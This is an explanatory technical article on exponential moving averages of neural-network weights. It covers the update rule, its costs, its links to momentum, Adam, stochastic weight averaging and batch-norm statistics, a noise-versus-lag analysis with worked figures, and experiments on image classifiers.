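# Exponential moving averages of network weights: accuracy, calibration, agreement between runs, and batch-norm statistics

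## What an exponential moving average of weights is

An exponential moving average of weights, or weight EMA, is a second copy of a neural network that a training program maintains alongside the network it is training. A network's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and training adjusts them a little at every step. The program updates the copy only by moving each of its weights, after every step, a small fraction of the way towards the current value of the same weight in the network being trained. The copy therefore holds a running average of that network's recent weights, and people evaluate and use the copy in place of the trained network.

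*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) is the most complete single study of the method, though it covers only image classification. In its experiments, averaged models were usually more accurate than ordinarily trained models, agreed more with each other across runs, and gave more reliable probabilities.

### Training by stochastic gradient descent

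A training set is a collection of examples with their right answers, such as photographs labeled with the name of the object in each. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

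Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples instead. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, sets the step out in one line, here with w for the weights:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t)·g(t)

Here η(t) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g(t) is the gradient on the current batch. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average over random draws, but the gradient from any single batch differs from it by a random amount. The resulting variation in the updates is called gradient noise. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 100, one pass through them (an epoch) takes 500 steps, each with its own error.

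Early in training the noise hardly matters, because the loss falls quickly anyway. Later the weights get close to a good solution and then fluctuate around it. The usual remedy is learning-rate decay, which shrinks the step size towards the end of training so that the weights settle. Classical theory requires the step sizes to add up to infinity, so that the weights can reach the solution from anywhere, and their squares to add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. Learning-rate schedules for neural networks follow these conditions less strictly. For example, Morales-Brotons and colleagues raised the learning rate for five epochs and then lowered it along a cosine curve until it was nearly zero.

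The optimiser is the algorithm that carries out the training steps, and the weights it updates are the online weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. People usually use the last checkpoint, or the one that scores best on held-out data, as the finished model. Averaging also uses other checkpoints from near the end of training, because they too contain information about where the good solution lies.

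### The recursion and the weights it gives to the past

Write w(t) for the online weights after step t and avg(t) for the averaged weights. The update is

avg(t+1) = α·avg(t) + (1−α)·w(t+1)

and it applies to each weight separately. The decay rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the old average that survives each update. At α = 0 the copy is simply the online network; at α = 1 it never moves from its starting point. PyTorch's *torch.optim.swa_utils.get_ema_avg_fn*, a function in a widely used software library for neural networks, implements exactly this rule. It starts the average at the network's own weights, avg(0) = w(0), and sets α to 0.999 unless the user chooses otherwise.

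The recursion needs only the previous average and the newest weights, yet every earlier value is still present in the result. Replacing avg(t) by its own definition, then avg(t−1) by its definition, and so on back to the start gives the unrolled form:

avg(t) = (1−α)·[w(t) + α·w(t−1) + α²·w(t−2) + … + α^(t−1)·w(1)] + α^t·w(0)

Each step further into the past multiplies the weights' share of the average by α. The shares therefore form a geometric series, and the average is called "exponential" because they shrink at this rate. They always add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average.

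Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, then fluctuates near 2.0 for four steps, and we average it with a decay rate of 0.9, which is far lower than usual.

| Step | Online weight | Average after the step | Share of this value in avg(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6561 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.0729 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.275 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3475 | 0.1 |

The online weight moves by as much as 1.0 in a single step, while the average rises slowly. The average also lags well behind the online weight because the starting value still accounts for about 66% of the total weighting after four updates.

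Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba's paper on the Adam optimiser, *Adam* (2014), instead starts the average at zero and divides it by 1 − α^t before each use. In the example, the undivided sum after four steps is 0.6914 and the divisor is 0.3439, so the corrected average is 2.01. This is much closer to the values the online weight has taken, because the correction removes the starting value from the average. The two versions converge as training goes on, but slowly at high decay rates. With α = 0.999, the starting weights still account for 37% of an average initialised at them after 1,000 updates, and 0.7% after 5,000.

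The averaging window is roughly 1/(1−α) updates long, which is 10 updates at α = 0.9, 100 at α = 0.99 and 1,000 at α = 0.999. A small change in α can therefore matter a lot, since going from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the window ten times as long. The most recent N updates make up 1 − α^N of the average, which is about 63% when N equals the window (65% at α = 0.9), and earlier updates make up the rest.

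The window is measured in updates of the average, which may be less frequent than training steps. Morales-Brotons and colleagues updated their averages every 16 steps and found no difference in results from updating every step. Their largest decay rate, 0.998, gives a window of 500 updates, or about 8,000 training steps. Comparing values of α between papers therefore requires knowing each paper's update interval. Updating every T steps at rate α discounts old weights as fast as updating every step at rate α^(1/T), so 0.984 every 16 steps corresponds to about 0.999 every step.

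### What the copy costs

The program has to store one additional number for every weight. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.7 million weights, Morales-Brotons and colleagues report that this takes 90.43 MB. They consider the extra storage acceptable for most networks in practical use, except foundation models, the very large general-purpose models whose weights are already hard to fit in memory. Training also uses memory for activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for each example in the batch, which usually take up far more memory than the weights. For that reason, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* that a similar averaging method adds around 10% to memory use, even for large networks.

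The added computation is even smaller. A training step runs a whole batch forward and backward through the network to compute the gradient, whereas updating the average takes a couple of multiplications and an addition per weight. The update needs no gradient, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils* turns off gradient tracking during it.

A weight EMA does not change training if the average stays outside the training loop. The copy is computed from the online weights and has no effect on them, so a run with an EMA passes through the same online weights as an otherwise identical run without one. A practitioner can therefore add the copy to an existing training program, compare the two sets of weights at the end and delete whichever does worse. Some methods feed the averaged model's predictions back into training, and then the choice of α also affects the online weights.

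### Momentum, Adam and ensembles

Moving averages appear in several other places in deep learning, and the shared vocabulary causes confusion. SGD with momentum moves the weights along a running combination of recent gradients, where plain SGD uses only the latest one. Adam keeps two averages, one of the gradients and one of their squares:

m(t) = β₁·m(t−1) + (1−β₁)·g(t)

v(t) = β₂·v(t−1) + (1−β₂)·g(t)²

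It then steps in the direction of m(t), dividing each weight's step by roughly the square root of v(t). *An Improved Adaptive PID Optimizer with Enhanced Convergence and Stability* (2026) points out that the rate β₁ plays much the same role as the momentum coefficient in SGD. *Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes the first average as smoothing the variation between samples and the second as keeping brief spikes in the gradient from disrupting the step size.

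The formulas have the same form as the one for weights, but they average gradients, which are directions of movement, rather than weights, which are positions. The averaged gradients determine the next step, so changing β₁ alters every later online weight, while changing α in a weight EMA outside the loop alters none. A training program can use both. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained all their networks with momentum and averaged the resulting weights, and the original Adam paper presents weight averaging as an optional one-line addition to the optimiser, which already keeps two averages of its own.

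An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and averages their predictions. This often improves accuracy, but as Izmailov and colleagues note, k networks need k times the computation for every prediction. A weight EMA produces a single network that needs no more computation to run than the original. Averaging weights does not give the same result as averaging predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Weight averaging depends on the checkpoints lying close together in one valley of the loss surface, as successive checkpoints of a single run generally do.

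### Stochastic weight averaging

The nearest relative of the weight EMA is stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an equal-weight average of checkpoints from the last part of training. Izmailov and colleagues start from a network that has completed its normal training, or perhaps three quarters of it. They continue with a learning rate that either stays constant or repeatedly falls and jumps back up, so that the weights keep moving around the region of good solutions. At the end of every epoch, or at the low point of every learning-rate cycle, the program adds the current checkpoint to the average:

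avg ← (n·avg + w)/(n+1)

Here n is the number of checkpoints already in the average. This is the EMA recursion with a decay rate of n/(n+1), which rises from 1/2 for the second checkpoint to 9/10 for the tenth. The rising rate gives every checkpoint equal influence on the average, whereas a fixed α gives older checkpoints less. SWA must therefore start late enough to exclude poor early weights, but a weight EMA can start at the first step because the influence of those weights decays.

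The two methods are similar enough that PyTorch handles both with one class. By default, the class takes an equally weighted average, and the user passes in a different averaging function to get an EMA.

### Batch norm and its own moving average

Many image networks also keep a moving average in their batch-normalisation (batch-norm) layers, separate from any average of the weights. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced these layers to make training faster and more stable, and reported that one image classifier matched its original accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. An image network groups its activations into channels, each of which responds to some feature of the image. During training, a batch-norm layer computes each channel's mean and variance over the current batch, subtracts the mean from each activation, and divides by the square root of the variance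 (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If a channel has mean 2 and variance 4, an activation of 5 becomes (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. The layer then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, so that the network can undo the normalisation where that helps.

The procedure makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. This does no harm during training, but at evaluation the same image should always get the same output, so the layer switches to fixed, stored values of the mean and variance. To get these values, Ioffe and Szegedy froze the weights after training, ran training batches through the network and averaged the means and variances they measured. They mentioned moving averages only as a way to track a model's accuracy during training.

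Software libraries made that second option the standard one. During training the layer maintains running statistics, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* updates them after each batch by default as

running value ← 0.9 · running value + 0.1 · value from the current batch

If a channel's running mean is 1.5 and the new batch has mean 2.0, the running mean becomes 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.55. PyTorch calls the factor 0.1 "momentum". The name is confusing because the factor is unrelated to an optimiser's momentum, according to the documentation, and because it is the share given to the new value, so it corresponds to 1−α rather than α.

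A network with batch norm and a weight EMA keeps two moving averages. The weight EMA averages weights, often over thousands of training steps. Batch norm's running statistics average the means and variances of the online network's activations, by default over about ten batches. The two averages have independent decay rates, and updating one does not update the other.

PyTorch also stores the learned scale and shift of a batch-norm layer separately from its running statistics. The scale and shift are parameters, which the optimiser trains, while the statistics are buffers, which it doesn't change. Code that averages only parameters therefore leaves out the statistics. PyTorch's averaging class has an option to average the buffers too. NequIP, a library for simulating atoms with neural networks, averages only the weights. Morales-Brotons and colleagues gave their averaged model a moving average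 of the online network's statistics. In all three cases, the statistics come from networks other than the averaged one, and they can fit it badly if the averaging window is long enough.

### History

The idea is older than deep learning. SGD descends from an algorithm that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951, which began stochastic approximation, the study of how to find a solution from noisy measurements. The algorithm is sensitive to step sizes. In a 1988 Cornell technical report, David Ruppert proposed taking larger steps than the theory of the time recommended and averaging all the points along the way. Boris Polyak independently had the same idea. Polyak and Juditsky (1992), in *Acceleration of stochastic approximation by averaging*, proved that the averaged sequence converges at the highest possible rate for a range of classical problems. The key condition, as Kushner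 and Yang (1993) loosely summarize it in *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates*, is that the step sizes shrink more slowly than 1/n.

These theorems assume a well-behaved problem, typically one with a single best solution. The loss surface of a neural network is not like that, so the classical results give a reason to try averaging on a network but do not guarantee that it works. They also concern an equal average of every point from the first step onwards, and early points can lie far from the solution. Lakshmanan describes later variants such as tail averaging, which uses only the last m points. The exponential moving average addresses the same problem by steadily reducing the weight given to early points.

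*Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization* briefly suggested a weight EMA for neural networks in 2014. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, used the averaged model during training for semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the training examples have labels. A "student" network learns by gradient descent, and its "teacher" is a weight EMA of the student. Both receive the same image with different random disturbances, and the student is penalized when its prediction differs from the teacher's. This penalty needs no label, so the student can also learn from unlabelled images. An earlier method, Temporal Ensembling, averaged the predictions for each training image instead of the weights, and could update each average only once per epoch, whereas the teacher's weights are updated after every training step.

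Tarvainen and Valpola tested the method on photographs of house numbers, with labels for 250 of the 73,257 training images. The error rate was 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for a similar method in which the student was its own teacher. They evaluated both methods with averaged weights, so the gap measures the effect of a better teacher on training, not the effect of averaging at evaluation. With labels for every image, both methods had an error rate of 2.50%.

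In 2018, Izmailov and colleagues introduced SWA, which brought equal-weight averaging back for ordinary supervised training. They thought exponential averaging smoothed the path of SGD but did not perform very differently from it. Morales-Brotons and colleagues later found that exponential averaging improved results about as much as SWA did.

Meanwhile, the EMA teacher had spread to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to represent images without labels. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trace its use through BYOL and MoCo in 2020 and DINO in 2021. The MoCo paper calls the averaged network a "momentum encoder", which adds to the confusion over that word. In DINO, the teacher outperformed the student throughout training. Most of this work treated the average as one component of a larger system, which made it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from averaging and motivated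 the 2024 study.

Weight EMAs are now also common in image generators, particularly diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. *Exponential Moving Average (EMA) in PyTorch*, a practitioner's guide by vinesmsuic, lists these models and generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator, among the cases where the averaged copy usually does better. This is a rule of thumb from practice, not a measurement. Scientific software uses weight EMAs too: NequIP loads the averaged weights by default when it builds a model for evaluation.

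## How averaging removes noise and adds lag

A weight EMA cancels part of the random fluctuation that gradient noise causes in the online weights, but it also lags behind any progress they are still making. Whether the averaged model predicts better than the online model depends largely on which effect is bigger. A model with a single weight is enough to calculate both effects.

### Fluctuation around a minimum

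Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, use such a model to interpret their experiments on image generators. The loss is a parabola with its minimum at zero:

L(w) = ½·d·w²

The curvature d says how quickly the slope changes. A large d means a steep-sided valley and a small d a flat one. The true gradient at w is d·w, and the gradient on a batch adds a random error ξ with mean zero and variance σ². A step of SGD with a constant learning rate η is then

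w(t+1) = w(t) − η·(d·w(t) + ξ(t)) = b·w(t) − η·ξ(t), where b = 1 − ηd

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by b and adds a new random displacement. If ηd is between 0 and 2, then b is between −1 and 1, and the effect of the starting point shrinks toward zero. The noise persists, because even a weight exactly at the minimum moves by −ηξ at the next step.

The new error is independent of the current position, so the variances add: the variance after a step is b² times the old variance, plus η²σ². It stops changing when it reaches

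V = η²σ²/(1−b²) = ησ²/(d(2−ηd))

With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the variance V in a steep valley with d = 1 is 0.053, so the weight is typically 0.23 from the minimum. In a flat valley with d = 0.01, the variance is 5.0 and the typical distance is 2.2. The weight is about ten times as far from the minimum in the flat valley, but the loss also rises more slowly there. The average excess loss, ½dV, is 0.026 in the steep valley and 0.025 in the flat one. When ηd is small, it is close to ησ²/4 whatever the curvature.

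Training for longer at the same learning rate doesn't reduce this loss. Hu and colleagues give a standard bound on the size of the gradient for smooth losses of any shape. It has the same structure, with one term that shrinks during training and another, proportional to ησ², that doesn't shrink.

Displacements also last longer in the flat valley. A displacement shrinks by the factor b at each step, so it takes about 1/(ηd) steps to fade, which is 10 steps in the steep valley and 1,000 in the flat one. Positions k steps apart have a correlation of b^k, which affects how much noise averaging can remove.

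### How much noise the average removes

Averaging a hundred measurements helps if their errors are independent, but does almost nothing if they all share the same error. The online weights at different training steps share part of their error, so averaging them helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

Let C be the covariance between the average and the online weight once both have settled into their long-run fluctuation. Substituting the two update rules gives C = αb·C + (1−α)·V, and so C = (1−α)·V/(1−αb). The variance of the average, V_avg, satisfies

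V_avg = α²·V_avg + (1−α)²·V + 2α(1−α)·b·C

and solving for it gives the fraction of the variance that remains after averaging:

V_avg/V = (1−α)(1+αb) / ((1+α)(1−αb))

This is below 1 for every α between 0 and 1, so in this model averaging always reduces the fluctuation, by an amount that varies greatly with curvature.

| ηd | Steps for an error to fade | Variance left, α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 | α = 0.9999 |
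|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.7% | 0.94% | 0.095% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

At α = 0.999, the variance falls about 106-fold in the steepest of these directions, halves in the middle one, and drops by only 1% in the flattest. When ηd is small and α is close to 1, the formula is roughly (1−α)/((1−α)+ηd). This fraction is the number of steps an error lasts divided by the sum of that number and the averaging window. A window of 1,000 updates covers a hundred separate errors if each lasts 10 steps, but only a small part of one error that lasts 100,000 steps.

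In directions where ηd is above 1, b is negative, so the weight jumps over the minimum at every step and consecutive errors have opposite signs. Averaging cancels most of these errors. At ηd = 1.9 and α = 0.999, it reduces the variance about 38,000-fold.

A real network has millions of weights, but near a minimum its loss is approximately quadratic, and we can choose directions in weight space that each behave like the single weight above. Averaging removes noise along the steep directions and has little effect along the flat ones.

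Two simplifications affect how far this result applies in practice. The formula for V assumes the weight has had time to settle, which at ηd = 0.00001 takes on the order of 100,000 steps, or 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100. In a shorter run, the noise in flat directions hasn't fully built up, so it is smaller than V suggests. The model also assigns the same noise variance σ² to every direction. If steep directions receive more gradient noise than flat ones, as they do in linear regression, averaging removes a larger share of the total noise.

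### The cost along a direction of progress

Now suppose a weight moves steadily, by v at every step. Each update closes a fraction 1−α of the gap between the average and the online weight. The gap is constant when the average also moves by v per step, which requires a gap of v/(1−α) just before each update and α·v/(1−α) just after it. The average therefore trails the online weight by α/(1−α) steps, which is 9 at α = 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999.

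Patsenker, Li and Kluger (2023), in *Exponential weight averaging as damped harmonic motion*, describe the same behavior as two particles joined by a spring with strong damping. One particle represents the online weights and the other represents the average. The online weights have infinite mass, so they pull the average along but are not pulled back. If the average starts at the online weights, the lag builds up gradually. At α = 0.999, the lag after the first 1,000 steps is about 632 steps.

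Lag does no harm when the online weights fluctuate around a fixed point, because the old positions are then as good as the new ones. It matters when training is still making progress, and the size of the effect again depends on curvature. In a very flat direction with ηd = 0.00001, the expected distance from the minimum shrinks by 0.001% per step. An average with α = 0.999 is therefore only about 1% farther from the minimum than the online weight, and averaging has almost no benefit or harm in this direction.

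The lag does more harm in somewhat steeper directions. At ηd = 0.0005, the average's expected distance from the minimum eventually becomes twice that of the online weight, while averaging removes only a third of the variance. Averaging still helps if the online weight is already close to the minimum, because the noise then dominates, but it makes the model worse if the online weight is still far away. Some variants of the EMA try to correct for the lag.

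### Lag and noise as coordinates

An EMA is one of many ways to combine recent weights, and these methods can be compared by how much noise they remove and how much lag they add. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, split the weights at every step into a shared path and a random part. The shared path is the mean over many imagined runs that start from the same weights but see the data in different orders. The random part is one actual run's deviation from that mean.

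An averaging rule gives the share s(k) to the checkpoint that is k checkpoints old, and the shares add up to 1. Wang and colleagues describe every rule by two numbers:

lag = Σ k·s(k)  and  noise = Σ s(k)²

The lag is the average age of the weights in the mix. The noise is the fraction of the random variance that remains if the random parts of different checkpoints are uncorrelated. The last checkpoint alone has lag 0 and noise 1. A uniform average of M checkpoints has lag (M−1)/2 and noise 1/M. An EMA that has run for a long time has lag α/(1−α) and noise (1−α)/(1+α), which is the one-weight formula with b = 0.

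In their experiments Wang and colleagues saved 10 checkpoints, 500 training steps apart, near the end of training. The rules they discuss then lie at these points, with α = 0.8 per checkpoint as an example of an EMA:

| Rule | Lag in checkpoints | Lag in training steps | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EMA, α = 0.8 | 2.8 | 1,400 | 0.138 |
| Shares falling in a straight line with age | 3 | 1,500 | 0.127 |
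| Uniform average | 4.5 | 2,250 | 0.1 |

No averaging rule can minimize both lag and noise. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given lag, noise is lowest when each checkpoint's share falls linearly with its age, reaching zero if the set of checkpoints goes back far enough. The EMA in the table comes close to the minimum noise for its lag, which is 0.135.

A long-running EMA does slightly worse by this measure. At α = 0.999, its lag is 999 steps and its noise is 1/1,999, the same as for a uniform average over the last 1,999 steps. Shares that decline linearly with age would give 11% less noise at the same lag. This small disadvantage is worth accepting because an EMA doesn't require keeping old checkpoints.

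The assumption about correlation is a bigger concern. In the one-weight model, positions 500 steps apart are practically independent at ηd = 0.1, but their correlation is 0.61 at ηd = 0.001 and 0.995 at ηd = 0.00001. A uniform average of ten checkpoints spaced this far apart would leave 10% of the variance if they were independent. It leaves about 33% at ηd = 0.001 and nearly all of it at ηd = 0.00001. The noise coordinate is therefore accurate for steep directions but overstates how much noise averaging removes in flat ones.

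The best balance between noise and lag depends on how the model will be used after training. Wang and colleagues study quantisation, which stores each weight in a few bits to make a trained model cheaper to run. In their analysis, the error from rounding grows with the noise in the weights and is proportional to 1/(2^B − 1)² for B bits, so for the same noise it is 25 times as large at 2 bits as at 4. They tested this on language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With the smallest model, straight-line shares, which lag less, gave better predictions than a uniform average at 4 bits, but the uniform average, which has less noise, was better at 2 bits, as the analysis predicts.

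### A theorem for linear regression

Lag and noise describe the weights, but we also need to know how they affect the loss. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (Li and Gu, 2025) works out the loss of an averaged model for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The squared-error loss is exactly quadratic, and its curvature λᵢ in direction i is the variance of the inputs along that direction. Training uses a new random example at every step and a constant learning rate.

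After N steps, the expected loss of the average exceeds the best possible loss by at most the sum of a bias and a variance. The bias is what remains of the error in the starting weights:

bias = Σ λᵢ · (initial error in direction i)² · rᵢ²

rᵢ = [ηλᵢ·α^N − (1−α)(1−ηλᵢ)^N] / [ηλᵢ − (1−α)]

The factor rᵢ mostly follows the slower of two decays. Without averaging, the initial error shrinks like (1−ηλᵢ)^N. The weight of the starting value in the average shrinks like α^N. In steep directions, where ηλᵢ is larger than 1−α, the average decays more slowly and delays the reduction in error. In flat directions, training itself is slower, so averaging adds little delay.

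With α = 0.999 and N = 3,000, for example, the average retains 5% of the initial error in a direction with ηλᵢ = 0.1, while the online weights retain almost none. In a direction with ηλᵢ = 0.00001, the average retains 98% and the online weights 97%.

The main part of the variance comes from noise in the numbers to be predicted. Up to constant factors it equals

σ² · Σ min{1−α, ηλᵢ, Nη²λᵢ²}

where σ² is now the variance of that noise. The one-weight model accounts for all three terms. In regression the gradient noise in direction i has variance σ²λᵢ, so it is stronger in steep directions. Putting σ²λᵢ in place of σ² gives an excess loss of about σ²ηλᵢ/4 without averaging. Multiplying by the fraction that averaging leaves, (1−α)/((1−α)+ηλᵢ), gives a result within a factor of two of σ²/4 times the smaller of 1−α and ηλᵢ. The third term applies to directions so flat that N steps are too few for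 the fluctuation to settle.

Averaging thus limits the noise from any one direction to 1−α. Li and Gu simulated a problem with 2,000 directions whose curvatures fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with a learning rate of 0.2 and 3,000 steps. The limit applies in only the 6 steepest directions at α = 0.995, and in 14 at α = 0.999. But these few directions produce most of the noise, so averaging still removes most of it despite leaving flat directions almost unchanged. The sum in the formula falls from about 0.32 without averaging to 0.055 at α = 0.995 and 0.022 at α = 0.999.

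Raising α lowers the variance but makes the bias decay more slowly, so the best value balances the two. Li and Gu point out that when α is extremely close to 1, part of the reduction in variance comes from the large share of the starting weights in the average, which add no randomness but also reflect no training.

In simulations with α at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, 0.999 gave the lowest variance throughout. The bias fell much faster at first with the two smaller values, but by step 3,000 all three had reached a similar level. Li and Gu suggest that the flattest directions dominate the bias by then, and the decay in those directions does not depend on α.

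The theorem also allows a comparison with other ways of producing the final weights. For tail averaging, s is the number of early steps left out of the average.

| Final weights | Decay of the bias | Noise in direction i, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Online weights | Exponential in N | min{ηλᵢ, Nη²λᵢ²} |
| Uniform average of all steps | Polynomial in N | min{1/N, Nη²λᵢ²} |
| Tail average | Exponential in s | min{1/(N−s), ηλᵢ, Nη²λᵢ²} |
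| EMA | Exponential in N | min{1−α, ηλᵢ, Nη²λᵢ²} |

The noise terms of the EMA and the tail average match when (1−α)(N−s) = 1, which means the tail is as long as the averaging window. At α = 0.999, this tail is 1,000 steps long. The coordinates of Wang and colleagues gave 1,999 steps for the same α. The two results are compatible because Li and Gu's comparison ignores constant factors such as 2.

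According to Li and Gu, the EMA has an advantage when training has no fixed end. If s is fixed in advance and training continues, early weights stay in the tail average and its bias falls only polynomially, whereas their share of an EMA keeps shrinking exponentially. This advantage disappears when the length of the run is known. Li and Gu's inequality implies that the EMA's bias factor is then at least 1/√e, or about 61%, of that of a tail average with the matching window, and it can be far larger. In the example above, the EMA retains 5% of the initial error in the steep direction, while a tail average over the last 1,000 of the 3,000 steps retains practically none.

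### What remains unproved for the EMA

Li and Gu prove both an upper and a lower bound. The two have the same bias, and their label-noise terms match up to constants. The rest of the variance comes from the random choice of inputs and is present even without label noise. It differs between the bounds because only the upper bound includes a contribution from the initial error in steep directions. Earlier bounds for tail averaging had the same gap.

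Zhao, Li and Gu (2026), in *Settling the Burn-in Gap*, close the gap between the earlier upper and lower bounds for tail averaging and find that both were loose. The upper bound was too high because part of the initial error stays in the steep directions and dies out exponentially during the discarded steps. The lower bound was too low because it left out the error that each random input scatters into flat directions, where it fades so slowly that it survives into the averaging window.

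The example has two directions, exact labels and an initial error of 1 in the steep direction only. With a learning rate of 0.1, 1,000 discarded steps and 1,000 averaged ones, the excess loss is at least about 10⁻⁸ under the new bound. The old lower bound was below 10⁻⁹⁷. Both numbers are tiny, but the new bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, while the old one shrinks exponentially.

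The matching bounds need a condition that limits how much the scattered error can compound, and a small enough learning rate guarantees it. The theorems do not cover the EMA, so they do not give the exact size of the noise that a poor starting point adds to it. Zhao and colleagues note that the same gap remains in Li and Gu's bounds. The gap does not affect the label-noise term or the trade-off in α.

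### When the average settles in the wrong place

Everything so far assumes a quadratic loss, which is symmetric around its minimum. Fluctuations to the left and right then cancel, and the average of a long run is centered on the minimum. Hu and colleagues show that this fails for a lopsided valley. Their example is

f(w) = w²/2 + a·(sin w − w), with a between 0 and 1

The minimum is still at zero, but the curvature is 1 − a·sin w, which is lower just to the right of zero than just to the left. The pull back toward zero is therefore weaker when noise pushes a weight to the right, so the fluctuation is not centered on zero.

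The size of the shift follows from a short argument. Once the fluctuation has settled, the mean position no longer changes, so the mean slope must be zero. The slope is w + a·(cos w − 1), and therefore

mean of w = a·(1 − mean of cos w)

This is positive whenever there is any noise, since the cosine is below 1 almost everywhere. An EMA is a weighted average of positions that all have this mean, so it has the same mean. Raising α makes the EMA fluctuate less around that mean but does not move the mean to the minimum.

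The lemma proves that this error exists but does not determine how large it is in a real network, whose loss can be lopsided in many directions at once. With a = 0.5, σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the mean lies about 0.013 to the right of the minimum. The extra loss at that point is about 0.00009, roughly 300 times less than the 0.026 that fluctuation adds to the loss of the online weights, so averaging removes nearly all of the excess loss in this example. For small learning rates, the shift is proportional to the learning rate, so halving the learning rate halves the shift and cuts the extra loss to a quarter.

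## Averaging compared with lowering the learning rate

Learning-rate decay removes fluctuation in the weights by shrinking the steps, while a weight EMA leaves the steps large and smooths out the same fluctuation afterwards. If averaging were enough without decay, training could run at a constant learning rate and stop at any time, whereas a decay schedule usually requires choosing the length of the run in advance. Experimental results differ on whether averaging is enough, partly because of differences in how the two methods were tuned.

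### Why smaller steps also remove noise

In the one-weight model, the fluctuation grows with the learning rate, so lowering the rate reduces it. Hu and colleagues solve one case exactly. They set the rate at step t to η/(2 + tηd), which eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. The online weight is then

w(t) = [(2 − ηd)·w(0) − η·(ξ(0) + ξ(1) + … + ξ(t−1))] / (2 + (t−1)ηd)

Every gradient error ξ contributes equally to this sum, so decaying the learning rate makes the online weight itself a kind of average. Its variance falls roughly as 1/t, reaching 0.00049 after 2,000 steps with η = 0.1, d = 1 and σ = 1. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, a weight EMA with α = 0.999 settles at almost the same variance, 0.00050.

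The two methods differ in how far training gets along flat directions. After 2,000 steps the decayed rate is about 0.0005, a hundredth of its starting value. Under the same decaying rate, a second weight in a flat valley with d = 0.01 covers only 4.5% of the distance to its minimum. At the constant rate it covers 86%, and its EMA, which lags, covers 59%. Practical schedules avoid much of this slowdown by keeping the rate high for most of the run and lowering it late.

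Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, explain the same trade-off by comparing the loss surface to a river valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downstream, the direction of long-term progress. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream quickly, but noise keeps bouncing them between the walls, so the loss stays high. Decaying the rate lets them settle to the floor but slows their movement downstream. Averaging positions on opposite walls gives a point near the floor while the online weights keep moving quickly. The comparison also explains why the loss of a constant-rate run can look flat for a long time and then drop sharply once decay begins.

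### An early peak in image classification

Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested how weight averaging and learning-rate decay interact on three small-image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, on all three. On CIFAR-100 they also trained WideResNet-28-10, a deeper and much wider relative, and VGG-16, an older design without batch norm.

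The optimiser was SGD with Nesterov momentum, which measures the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the weights. Each batch held 128 images. Runs lasted 200 epochs on the CIFAR sets and 150 on Tiny-ImageNet, with a short warm-up followed by cosine decay. Each run had five weight EMAs, with α at 0.968, 0.984, 0.992, 0.996 and 0.998, updated every 16 steps. The longest averaging window covered about 20 epochs of CIFAR. At the start, α was capped at (t+1)/(t+10) so that the averages quickly forgot the untrained weights.

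They chose the initial learning rate and a stopping epoch by training on a random 80% of the training images and evaluating on the remaining 20%. For the averaged model, they selected two stopping epochs, one with the best held-out accuracy and one with the lowest held-out loss. They then retrained on all the training images and compared the average at the chosen epoch with the final online weights, without adjusting anything on the test set. The main results use α = 0.998 with batch-norm statistics recomputed once after training, and every figure is a mean over three runs.

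The averaged ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was more accurate than the online network throughout training. Its accuracy rose quickly and peaked near epoch 150 of 200, when the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate to about 15% of its maximum, then fell as the rate continued to drop. By the end, the online weights barely moved, so the two models were nearly identical. The mean stopping epochs on the held-out images show a similar pattern for the other networks.

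| Network and data | Length of run | Online weights, best accuracy | EMA, best accuracy | EMA, lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 198 | 146 | 125 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 192 | 150 | 118 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 182 | 127 | 82 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 189 | 149 | 125 |
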